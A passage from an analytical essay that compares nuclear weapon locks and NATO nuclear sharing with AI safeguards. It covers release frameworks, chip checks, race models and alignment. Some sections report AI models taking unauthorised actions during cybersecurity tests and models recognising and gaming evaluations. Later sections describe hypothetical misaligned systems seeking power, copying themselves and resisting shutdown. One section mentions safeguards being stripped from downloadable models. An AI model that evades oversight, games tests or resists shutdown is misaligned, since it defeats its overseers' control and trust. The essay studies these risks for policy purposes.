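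But the vaults brought the bombs close to aircraft fuel and conventional munitions. The Air Force therefore required crews to keep the vaults closed under normal conditions and limited the explosives allowed in each shelter. Guards also had more places to protect. Ramstein, the largest site, had 55 vaults, and the British base at Lakenheath had 33.

NATO hardly used the readiness that the vaults made possible. The first vaults became operational in September 1990, at Büchel in Germany, and the last in April 1998, at Incirlik. By then NATO had stopped keeping loaded aircraft at the ends of runways, because the Soviet threat had gone. In 2005 Kristensen judged that in a crisis, flying bombs in from the United States would probably be easier than returning the aircraft in Europe to high readiness.

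### Whether the vaults kept bombs at their bases

The vault program shrank along with the stockpile. In 1986 the Air Force planned 437 vaults at 28 sites, including one in South Korea. It built 249, all in Europe, and several were soon empty. The United States removed its bombs from Nörvenich and Memmingen in Germany, Araxos in Greece, and Akinci and Balikesir in Turkey, although all five bases had vaults or were about to get them. Builders finished the vaults at the two Turkish bases in the autumn of 1997, a year after the American custodians had left.

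Better storage was an argument against one proposal to pull the bombs back. In 1991 the Soviet Union suggested that both sides move their remaining bombs in Europe from air bases to central storage, away from the aircraft. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney at first saw "some merits" in the idea. But NATO would have had to give up the vaults it was building, and Cheney worried that the few countries with central storage sites would face criticism. NATO went ahead with the vaults and kept the bombs next to the aircraft.

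This supports the version of the enabling claim about places and readiness, because a system meant to protect the bombs became a reason to keep them at the bases. It is uncertain how much the vaults influenced the decision to keep them there. Cheney's objection to singling out countries would have applied without the vaults, and NATO also valued having many members share the nuclear mission. Kristensen points out that later upgrades to the vaults suggested that NATO meant to keep the bombs for many years. In that case, NATO spent money on the vaults because it already wanted the bombs to stay.

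The vaults also made withdrawals easier to reverse, so officials could remove bombs in a calm period and keep the option of bringing them back. The Air Force left the vaults at four empty bases in caretaker status. Harold Smith, a former Pentagon official, said they were mothballed so that "if we chose to go back into those bases we can do it".

### Incirlik in 2016

Turkey is a hard test for the argument that locks make it tolerable to keep nuclear weapons in an unstable country. On the night of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdogan. Tanker aircraft from Incirlik air base, where the United States had roughly 50 nuclear bombs in vaults, refuelled some of the rebels' jets. The government put down the revolt, arrested the base's Turkish commander, General Bekir Ercan Van, and cut off outside power to the base for about a week.

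The arrest matters because nuclear sharing depends on the host to defend a base against outside attack, and the senior Turkish officer at Incirlik was accused of joining an attack on his own government. Nobody is known to have tried to reach the bombs, and an intruder would have had to get past the American guards, the vault and then the lock. These barriers would have allowed time for a rescue, but only if American forces could reach a base whose airspace and power the Turkish government controlled. The lock would also have been little help if a faction had surrounded the vaults and used the bombs as leverage.

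The bombs stayed, and the National Security Archive reports that 50 were still at Incirlik in October 2019, when a dispute over Syria revived the question. Keeping them there is consistent with locks having made the risk tolerable, but the United States had also kept its bombs in Turkey through the coup of 1960, when none had a lock. Staff of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy heard that NATO's supreme commander, General Lauris Norstad, had twice almost ordered an evacuation. Norstad denied it and said that officers had only routinely reviewed the standing evacuation plans. The weapons stayed again in 1975, before all the locks had been fitted.

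So the United States kept weapons in Turkey when none had locks, when some did and when all did. The fear of offending an ally is a simpler explanation for all three decisions than the locks. American officials do not publicly confirm that the bombs are at Incirlik, so they have not said whether the locks affected the 2016 decision.

Locks and vaults may still have made waiting safer. In 1974 crews had to take bombs off aircraft in the middle of a confrontation, but in 2016 the bombs were already underground and locked. Moving them out through an unstable country might have been more dangerous than leaving them there. Better control gave Washington less reason to act quickly, so a deployment could last longer without anyone deciding to extend it.

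An earlier withdrawal probably did more to reduce the danger. The leaders of the 2016 coup used Akinci air base as their headquarters. The United States had moved its bombs from that base to Incirlik 20 years earlier.

### The deployment in 2026

The bombs now in Europe are B61-12s, which are older bombs rebuilt with a guided tail that makes them more accurate. China Military Online's *NATO may accelerate forward deployment of nuclear forces* (2026) puts the number at about 100, at six bases in five countries. That matches the estimate Majnemer uses and is about a fifth of the number in 2005.

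Britain may be a sixth host, but this is less certain. Lakenheath had 110 American bombs in 2005, and the United States removed them a few years later. In July 2025 an American transport aircraft flew there from a nuclear storage base in New Mexico, and many analysts concluded that it had delivered B61-12s. *US may consider placing nukes in Poland, Baltic States, report says* (Höller, 2026) and *Poland and Lithuania confirm exploring a bigger role in nuclear deterrence* (Ciobanu, McNeil and Toropin, 2026) both count Britain among the current hosts. Neither the American nor the British government has confirmed this. If the analysts are right, the bombs have returned to a base that already had vaults.

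### Talks about new hosts

In 1996 NATO said it had "no intention, no reason, no plan" to put nuclear weapons in countries that joined later. In early June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the United States was discussing such deployments within the alliance. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania were interested in hosting American dual-capable aircraft, which can carry either nuclear or conventional weapons. The newspaper's sources said an agreement was not imminent.

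Poland and Lithuania confirmed they were in talks about nuclear deterrence, but the Polish deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, denied any plan to host the weapons. He told Polish Radio that hosting would be "an extremely serious matter" because of its political consequences. Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, said his country was "not standing on the sidelines".

On 17 June Finland's parliament lifted the country's ban on nuclear weapons. The next day NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every NATO member except France, issued its first statement since 2007, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe* (2026). The ministers agreed to modernise NATO's nuclear capabilities and strengthen its planning. In *NATO issues first nuclear statement in message to Moscow*, a NATO official told the UK Defence Journal that better planning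 would let allies make decisions "at the speed of relevance". This would improve the "always" side of the dilemma.

The ministers did not announce any new host. According to Bloomberg's sources, as summarized in the Chinese newspaper 参考消息's *北约防长发表罕见声明* (2026), the allies had not yet discussed putting American nuclear forces in more countries, and the changes in national law were meant to allow emergency transfers of weapons in a crisis. Their account conflicts with the Financial Times report unless the earlier talks were informal or involved only some of the allies.

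Permanent hosting would expose the bombs to the daily risks of another base. Emergency transfers would leave them elsewhere in peacetime but move them towards Russia when tension was highest, perhaps to bases without vaults or experienced custodians. On 18 June Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also announced a six-month review of American bases and forces in Europe, due to end in mid-December 2026.

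### Belarus and France

Russia has claimed a forward deployment of its own. In March 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia would station tactical nuclear weapons in Belarus but keep control of them, as the United States did with its weapons in Europe. Belarusian President Alexander Lukashenko later said that weapons had arrived. The Federation of American Scientists has described new security fences at a depot in central Belarus that could be meant for Russian warheads. But NATO saw no nuclear weapons in the country in June 2026, according to the headline of Reform.news' *NATO Sees No Nuclear Weapons in Belarus*. Russia may have prepared the site and trained Belarusian crews while keeping the warheads in Russia.

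Washington has long argued that keeping custody makes it acceptable to place nuclear weapons on an ally's territory. Putin's comparison suggests that the American example allows a rival to make the same argument, whether or not its locks and procedures are as good.

France is planning a different arrangement. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced "forward deterrence", a policy under which French nuclear strike aircraft could temporarily deploy to other European countries. By June, nine countries had agreed to take part in some way, including Poland, which might host French aircraft. The United States fitted locks for its allies because their pilots sat in aircraft loaded with American bombs. That problem would not arise under the French plan, because French crews would fly the aircraft. France could therefore disperse its weapons without relying on a lock to restrain the host,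 although it would still have to guard them on foreign bases.

### What officials say about American control

NATO regularly cites American control when it defends nuclear sharing. Its account of its nuclear policy says that the United States keeps "absolute control and custody" of its weapons in Europe. A February 2022 NATO factsheet gives that control as the reason sharing complies with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Giving Poland possession of the bombs would undermine this defence, so any wider hosting would require American control.

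Officials gave other reasons for widening nuclear sharing. NATO and Polish officials spoke in June 2026 of strengthening deterrence. The Financial Times's sources said that Washington wanted to show its commitment to Europe's nuclear protection while allies took on more of the conventional burden. A NATO official denied any link to American troop cuts and told Ciobanu and colleagues that work on adapting the nuclear forces had been under way for years. Russia's war against Ukraine and doubts about American support explain the timing better than improved locks do. The bombs already had locks in 1996, when NATO ruled out new hosts, and the improved code system has been in service since 2001.

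In 2005, Kristensen rejected the legal argument based on control. He replied that even if the treaty lapses in wartime, as the United States holds, allied air forces train for nuclear attack and equip their aircraft for it in peacetime. He considered this a double standard that makes it harder to persuade other countries not to build nuclear weapons.

Russian and Chinese critics object to nuclear sharing even though they do not dispute that Americans control the bombs. China Military Online describes the weapons as fully under American control and still argues that wider sharing will raise the risk of nuclear conflict. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, warned that nuclear weapons in Finland would threaten Russia and that Russia would respond. Washington can rely on a lock to stop a Finnish or Polish pilot from using a bomb without permission, but Moscow would still have to worry about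 an attack ordered by the American president.

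## Since 2020: AI safeguards as conditions of release, sale and military use

In 2020 Jason Matheny called for a "Permissive Action Link for AI", a safeguard that a country would want its rivals to have too. He was the founding director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and a member of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. A draft of the commission's final report, from early 2021, proposed research into ways to stop unauthorised people from using autonomous weapons or changing how they work. It added that the United States could, if appropriate, share these methods with Russia and China.

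A footnote in the draft cites the nuclear locks as the precedent, although it dates the sharing with the Soviet Union to the 1970s, about a decade too late. The commissioners were unsure whether AI had an equivalent. They wanted something that would reduce the risk of unauthorised or accidental escalation without making the AI system much better at fighting. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) used the comparison again to argue for talks with China on AI safety.

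Matheny and the commission treated the lock as a way to limit danger and did not ask whether its owner would then deploy more weapons. A nuclear lock passes the commission's test, because it does not make the bomb more powerful, but it could still encourage deployment. To find out whether AI safeguards have that effect, we have to look at decisions to release models, sell chips and equip armed forces.

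### Releasing a model once its safeguards are ready

Most leading AI companies have a written framework for managing the risks of more capable models. Many of these frameworks contain if-then commitments: if tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes further. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) presented them as a way to prepare for AI's risks "without unnecessarily slowing" the technology. So one aim was to let development continue wherever the safeguards were good enough.

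In 2025, 12 companies published or updated such frameworks, according to the second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Several companies also tested new models that year, could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and released them with added safeguards.

This is probably the clearest case in AI of a safeguard removing an objection. The companies already wanted to sell the models, but the test results were a reason to hold them back, and the safeguards addressed that concern. The companies might have released the models even without the safeguards, because most of the commitments were voluntary.

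Whether the condition for extra safeguards is met also depends on the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If a test misses a dangerous ability, the company releases the model without the extra safeguards.

### Anthropic's pauses in 2026

In late July 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported two incidents in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the company then stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks.

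Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams during the pause. The researchers who normally ran the first and largest stage of training worked on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security "exit criteria" before returning to its previous work.

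Those criteria required better control before work could resume. They removed an objection that Anthropic itself had raised, and its reasons for training models did not depend on safeguards.

The incidents came from relying too much on the tests' isolation from the outside world. The testers had switched off the models' normal cyber safeguards to see what the models could do, which seemed acceptable because the tests were supposed to be isolated. In one case, another organisation had set up the test environment incorrectly. The testers had relaxed one protection because they trusted another, much as new launch panels allowed Minuteman officers to sleep on duty.

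At the end of November, Anthropic held back again, delaying the training of its next model, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also announced a pause on the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic improves its misuse filters, which try to detect and block requests for help with things like cyberattacks.

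This pause could become better evidence that safeguards enable deployment than anything in the records of 1962. Kennedy's stated condition for resuming shipments was a set of strategy studies, and he sent the weapons before their locks were ready. Anthropic's stated condition is the safeguard itself. If the company releases the models after the filters improve, the safeguard will have made the release possible. If it releases them without better filters, for example because a competitor has pulled ahead, the condition will have mattered much less than it seemed.

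Amodei applies similar reasoning to Anthropic's whole business. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". By that account, Anthropic builds powerful AI partly because it thinks it can control the technology. He also gives other reasons, including AI's benefits for medicine and the need to keep authoritarian states from building it first.

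A reputation for safety may also contribute to AI development. Amodei says that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of them because of some responsible practice, and that other companies then took more interest in the same practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and concedes that it works best for a company in the lead, although being ahead also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic's strategy pushes its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate.

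Safety work also attracts the people who build the next model, so it does more than remove an objection. The size of this effect is unknown. Amodei says that Anthropic has also given up revenue and part of its lead for its mission, which would counteract this effect.

### When the condition gave way

Anthropic's earlier policy was stricter, at least as written. It required the company to halt training of a model that had crossed a set capability threshold if it could not be sure the model was safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

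No new safeguard had removed the objection to going ahead. Competition had made Anthropic less willing to bind itself in advance, much as promises to allies had outweighed the lack of locks on nuclear weapons in 1962. Even so, Anthropic stopped some of its training on its own later that year. A company's written policy is only a rough guide to what it will do, since it can still pause after dropping a promise to do so.

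GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the revised policy, reports two further arguments for the change. The first was that a pause might let less responsible developers take the lead. The second was that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model it tested had reached a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive safeguards or even a halt. Outsiders might then have got a misleading picture of the risk.

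As the second argument shows, any rule that makes deployment conditional on control has a weakness, because the people who decide whether the condition applies are often the people who want to deploy. In 1960 the Defense Department held that a guard beside a loaded allied aircraft kept the bomb in American custody, which let the department keep the aircraft on alert. An outside judge would help, but American policy gives the government only a small role. An executive order of June 2026 tells federal agencies to set a classified threshold for the most capable models. Developers may then let the government examine such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, as the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) explains.

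The programme is voluntary, so its reviews are not a condition of release. A review could still reassure customers, or officials who would otherwise want stricter rules.

### Checking where a chip is

Training and running the most capable AI models takes large numbers of specialised chips, and the United States restricts sales of these chips to China. Smugglers can evade the restrictions by buying chips in one country and moving them to another. One method intended to detect this is to send a chip a coded challenge from a computer at a known location and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres away. The chip must also be authenticated, because otherwise a different chip nearby could respond in its place.

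Such a check could allow more sales. An official who fears that a buyer in a third country will pass chips on to China has less reason to refuse a licence if the chips' location can be checked. This would extend the enabling claim to exports, with the location check in place of the lock.

Several prominent backers, however, present the checks as a way to make export controls work better, not as a reason to relax them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, wants mandatory location checks together with strong export controls and stricter enforcement, to keep chips away from "rogue actors". The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends research on verifying how computing power is used, and in the same list asks the government to close gaps in its chip controls. Mowshowitz notes that a chip security bill is one of three bills that Amodei asks Congress to pass. Amodei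 also wants the United States to maintain its export controls.

More ambitious designs would control what a chip does. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a second processor, sealed in with the AI chip, that could make verifiable claims about the chip's past and future behaviour. Countries could use it to check that a data centre was following agreed safety rules, or to stop its chips from running work that broke those rules.

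A government would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the devices. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart and examining a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand. If a manufacturer slipped n compromised devices into production, the chance that inspectors would examine at least one of them is

1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ

which comes to about 63 percent for 1,000 devices. That is a fair deterrent against secretly training a large model, which would take many chips. It does little against theft, because one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model, and the inspectors would have only a one in a thousand chance of picking it.

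A buyer would also worry about the seller. Aarne and Petrie warn that if one bloc of countries designed the controlling processor for another bloc's chips, it might build in a flaw that let it restrict those chips later. Pakistan had the same suspicion about American locks. Aarne and Petrie suggest using two processors, one from each bloc, and having the device shut down if the two disagree.

Their proposal would make AI agreements easier to verify, and some of those agreements would presumably let countries keep and use chips that a rival would otherwise want to deny them. But Aarne and Petrie present the technology mainly as a way to limit the spread of dangerous AI and enforce safety rules. Neither their design nor the location check has yet been the stated reason for a larger sale, so the claim that safeguards enable wider sales is still a prediction for chips.

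### Assurance as a route to military use

Military officials and their advisers have been more open about the link between safeguards and deployment. NSCAI did not discuss deployment in its passage on locks, but elsewhere in the same chapter of the draft it wrote that the Pentagon's "rigorous procedures" and ethical principles gave it confidence that the armed forces could field autonomous weapons and use them lawfully.

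The main procedure was a 2012 Pentagon directive, which requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon that can kill, once before development begins and again before the armed forces field it. Engineers must retest the weapon if they change how it operates.

In the published version, NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission held that properly designed and tested autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human authorised their use, and it opposed a global ban on them. Confidence in American procedures therefore helped it answer the objection that the weapons would be unlawful or unsafe. The draft gives separate reasons for opposing a ban, mainly that nobody had agreed on a definition, that inspectors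 could not verify compliance, and that Russia and China would probably not keep their commitments.

The commission faced another form of the always/never dilemma. It did not want as much human control as possible, because it thought that a person who had approved an attack need not approve every later step, and that requiring this approval might push commanders towards unguided weapons that would do more harm to civilians.

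The draft applied the enabling claim to the intelligence agencies, predicting that machines would lead a growing share of the analysis as analysts came to trust AI systems more. Yet it also urged the agencies to start automating every stage of their work immediately and to loosen their risk management so that they could adopt new technology faster. Demand for the technology came before the controls, as it had with NATO's nuclear weapons in the 1950s.

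Later officials made the same connection. Ben Buchanan, the White House's adviser on AI, told The Cipher Brief (2024) that a new national security memorandum was meant to keep American AI accelerating "in a way that's safe and responsible". He attributed the apparent tension between the memorandum and the administration's earlier AI rules to a disagreement about the role of safety and careful action in acceleration. In a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that a shared understanding of what AI can do would "build trust" and "enable adoption".

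Statements like these show that officials believe in the link or find it a useful argument, but not that a particular system went into service because of a safeguard. An official who wants both safety and speed has good reason to say that they go together.

According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic introduced a version of Claude for national security customers in June 2025, and after a Defense Department contract that July, Claude became the first frontier model authorised for classified networks. Anthropic kept two "red lines" that barred the government from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. These limits may have made the company and its staff more comfortable with military work, but nothing in this sequence of events suggests that the Pentagon made them a condition of deployment.

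Some armed forces have deployed systems with much less assurance. NSCAI's draft cites reports that Russia sent poorly performing ground robots with limited autonomy into combat in Syria. It also says that companies based in China were advertising armed drones as capable of lethal attacks without human control, and that China was exporting such weapons to the Middle East. The commission had an interest in portraying America's rivals as careless, but if these accounts are right, a government that badly wants a weapon may deploy it without good control.

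### Can safety research raise the total risk?

Some results from economists' models of races between AI developers bear directly on the enabling claim. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms can go on racing forever if the risk is low, but they do not if it is high. Research that reduced a high risk to a low one might therefore start a race.

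A much simpler model than theirs, with invented numbers, shows how this could increase the total risk. Suppose that each new generation of AI models has a probability p of causing a disaster. A developer can release one generation a year, or race and release four. Racing earns it an extra $3 billion, and a disaster would cost it $100 billion. Racing adds three generations, so the developer races only if

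3 × p × $100 billion < $3 billion

which means that p must be below 1 percent. Now suppose that safety researchers gradually bring p down from 1.5 percent.

| Risk per generation | What the developer does | Generations per year | Approximate risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | Holds back | 1 | 1.5% |
| 1.2% | Holds back | 1 | 1.2% |
| 0.75% | Races | 4 | 3% |
| 0.3% | Races | 4 | 1.2% |

The first improvement helps. The second lowers the risk per generation far enough to make racing worthwhile, and the yearly risk more than doubles. The research has to bring p below 0.375 percent, a quarter of its original value, before everyone is safer than at the start.

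The developer gains from this, because it has weighed the extra profit against its own losses, but most of the people a disaster would harm have no part in the decision. If the developer had to bear $150 billion of the damage instead of $100 billion, it would still hold back at 0.75 percent, and the same research would halve the risk. This is one argument for making AI companies pay for the harm they cause. Amodei says, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that new AI laws should not weaken the companies' existing liability.

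An older model leads to the opposite conclusion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) sets out the race that Armstrong and colleagues described in 2016. Each firm has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster if that firm wins. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins, because safety slows a firm down. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − e, where e measures how much a firm minds losing.

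Suppose that two firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Winning that way is worth about s − d to the follower, and losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can therefore afford to raise its safety until these are equal, which happens at

s = d/e

With a lead of 0.2 and an e of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. If research halved the speed that firms lose for each unit of safety, the leader would, by the same reasoning, choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20 percent.

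In this model safety research helps because the firms race whatever the risk and choose only how much safety to sacrifice. In the simpler model it can do harm because it reduces the risk that had kept the developer from racing. So the effect of better safeguards depends on whether fear of a disaster is currently holding anyone back. Anthropic's pauses suggest that it sometimes does, but the company's decision to drop its pledge in February 2026 suggests that competition can outweigh that fear.

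*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) tested whether people in such a race respond mainly to the risk they face, to their own taste for risk or to their position in the race. Participants chose between safe and unsafe development, and the researchers varied the maximum risk they could face. The main finding, given in the title, was that falling behind drove unsafe development. If companies behave in the same way, a safeguard that lowers the risk may cause less extra racing than the simple model predicts, and a rival's breakthrough may cause more. But a company that risks its business and other people's lives may weigh danger differently from a volunteer in a game.

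Racing also hinders safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that researchers use current AI systems to work on safety, and that doubling the pace of development halves the time they have with each generation before a more capable one replaces it. Competition also draws people and computing power away from safety work. In the example above, a developer that began to race would give its researchers three months with each generation instead of a year, just when they needed to cut the risk by half again to make up for the extra releases.

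## Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

An AI system is aligned, roughly speaking, if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Alignment research is supposed to make AI safer, but the enabling claim suggests that success could also spread AI into more dangerous uses:

1. Fear of losing control is part of what keeps owners from deploying a dangerous technology.
2. Reliable control reduces that fear.
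3. Owners who are less afraid deploy more.
4. AI resembles nuclear weapons in the respects that matter here.
5. So owners of AI that reliably obeys them will deploy it more widely and in riskier roles, including against rivals.

The build-up in Europe only weakly supports the idea that better control leads to more deployment. But AI differs from a warhead in ways that could make the effect stronger or weaker.

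### Fear and the decision to race

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically useful mental work. In the model, a pause is completely safe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of the AI, which is a catastrophe for both states. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C.

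Suppose that the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything and there is little doubt about the technology. If both pause, each has a 50 percent chance of a safe win. A state that races while the other pauses wins about 82 percent of the time, so racing is worth

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C)

This is more than 0.5 only if C is below about 1.6. States that think a catastrophe would be worse than that have no reason to break a joint pause.

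Roussel and colleagues assume that safety measures slow a state down, but their formula can also accommodate a safeguard that does not. If alignment research cut the risk from 15 to 5 percent without slowing anyone, racing would be worth 0.82 × (0.95 − 0.05C), and the threshold would rise to about 6.8. Two states with a C of 3 would keep to a pause before the research but break it afterwards, so making the technology safer would raise the risk of catastrophe from zero to 5 percent.

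However, the same two states might already have been racing, in which case the research would cut the risk by two thirds and do no harm. At a C of 3, a joint race is as stable as a joint pause, because a state in this model pauses while the other side is racing only if C is above about 8.9.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that rational states should cooperate instead of racing, because a race would increase the risks of war between great powers, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy. Alignment would directly address only loss of control, so a government that accepted their argument would still have reasons not to race even if it trusted its AI completely.

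Many people who want a halt would end it once AI could be shown to be safe and controllable. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. In a poll that Roussel and colleagues cite, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Much of this opposition would presumably fade if researchers met that condition.

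### How much restraint is there to remove?

Public opposition has not stopped companies from selling AI. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week. If companies will sell their systems regardless of the safeguards, better control cannot be what causes them to deploy those systems.

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) assumes more restraint than this. He calls a safety problem "legible" if company leaders and policymakers can understand it, and thinks they are unlikely to allow deployment while such a problem is plainly unsolved. Several readers disagreed in the comments. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving its chatbot, Grok. Another expected competition to push leaders into deploying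 a system even if they knew it had a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems.

Fear may also restrain real companies less than it restrained the participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Participants who made unsafe choices raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied, whereas a company can pass much of the damage on to other people.

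Still, some restraint exists. Anthropic has paused training and releases over safety, and Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can "erode trust and impede adoption" by customers. A hospital may let staff draft letters with AI but not let the AI change a patient's treatment. Where people already use AI but limit what it may do, better control would mainly lead them to give it riskier roles. The claim that control enables riskier uses is therefore more plausible for AI than the claim that it increases the number of systems deployed.

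### Solving the visible problem

Dai worries mainly about "illegible" problems, which are obscure or hard for decision-makers to grasp. Solving the legible ones brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the rest, so he thinks work on highly legible problems may do little good or even harm. In his view, researchers should first make the illegible ones easier to see. The nuclear comparison is strongest here, because the locks did not reduce the risk of accidents.

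A safeguard is less likely to backfire if it covers every danger. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a 2022 model of this by Robert Trager and colleagues. In the model, developers may respond to a safety improvement by taking more risk, even without competitors, and competition often makes the response larger. Total risk can rise as a result, but only under restrictive assumptions that rarely hold in practice. Dai's argument does not depend on those assumptions, because it concerns dangers that the safeguard does not address.

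Safeguards can also displace other precautions. *Notes on risk compensation* distinguishes two ways a laboratory may respond when outsiders make its technology safer. It may take more risk, or it may do less safety work of its own. The second response is similar to the Air Force relaxing the two-man rule for Minuteman crews.

### A bomb does not try to open its own lock

A permissive action link has to stop people, but an AI system may itself work against the restraints on it. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) gives a common reason to expect this of very capable systems. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system with the wrong goals would have a motive to acquire them and to keep people from interfering. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that a superintelligent system might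 copy itself across the internet or persuade people not to switch it off.

An external lock might not contain such a system, so developers are trying to shape its goals. That is harder than building a lock, and until they succeed, owners have a better reason for restraint than nuclear planners did.

If developers did succeed, the enabling effect could be stronger than it was for nuclear weapons. A lock slightly reduces readiness because crews must wait for the code. Alignment would help with both halves of the always/never dilemma, since an aligned system acts when its owner wants it to and not otherwise. It would also remove the danger many researchers fear most, whereas nuclear locks did nothing about the danger of a deliberate war.

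### What a passed test is worth

Engineers can count a lock's possible codes and try to break into it. But a working lock does not guarantee control. The launch codes for Minuteman missiles, for example, were reportedly set to all zeros.

Tests of AI behaviour are less conclusive because, as Rendall and colleagues note, a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one model in ten would disobey its owner in serious use, and that a test catches 90 percent of those models without failing any obedient ones. The chance that a model is disobedient then falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent once it passes. But if disobedient models usually recognise the test and behave well, so that it catches only 10 percent of them, the chance after a pass is still about 9 percent.

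The enabling claim depends on how much control owners think they have. Owners who know how weak the test is will stay cautious, which weakens the claim, but owners who trust it will deploy while relying on a safeguard that barely exists. Poor tests could therefore produce all of the extra deployment with little of the extra safety. Rendall and colleagues warn of complacency after apparent success with alignment, and compare it to the way states have come to behave as if nuclear deterrence will work forever because it has not yet failed.

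### Copies

The United States needed factories and scarce nuclear material to make each warhead, and governments kept the finished weapons. Once a company has trained an AI model, it can run as many copies as its computers and customers allow. Deployment can therefore grow much faster after an owner becomes confident, which strengthens the enabling claim. Copies also share flaws, so a fault in a widely used model could appear everywhere at once, whereas two bombs are unlikely to have the same accident on the same day.

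The claim is weaker for models that anyone can download, because the developer no longer decides who deploys them. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars was enough to modify such a model to be far more helpful in making agents that could cause a pandemic. People who strip out safeguards go ahead without waiting for better control. Governments would also find it hard to agree on limits, since AI is much harder to count than missiles.

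### AI has to be used to be worth anything

A nuclear bomb can deter an enemy for decades while locked in a vault, but an AI system earns its owner nothing until it answers questions or carries out tasks. Control also makes an AI system a better product, because a model that follows instructions is more useful than one that ignores them, whereas a lock does not make a bomb more destructive.

Alignment can overcome objections to deploying an AI system, but it can also cause deployment by creating demand that was not there before. In Europe, a lock could at most permit a deployment, because military commanders and allies wanted the weapons anyway.

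The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, began developing the method in the mid-2010s, and OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT. Nielsen argues that RLHF made the chatbot polite enough to succeed with the public, and that this success helped set off a race to build superintelligence. He expects later alignment techniques to have the same effect.

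Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, disputes this. He thinks others would have adopted the method anyway, and that ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations. A critic in the comments replied that Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which Microsoft seemed to have trained without RLHF, behaved so badly that it was not commercially viable. But that comparison relied on another commenter's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

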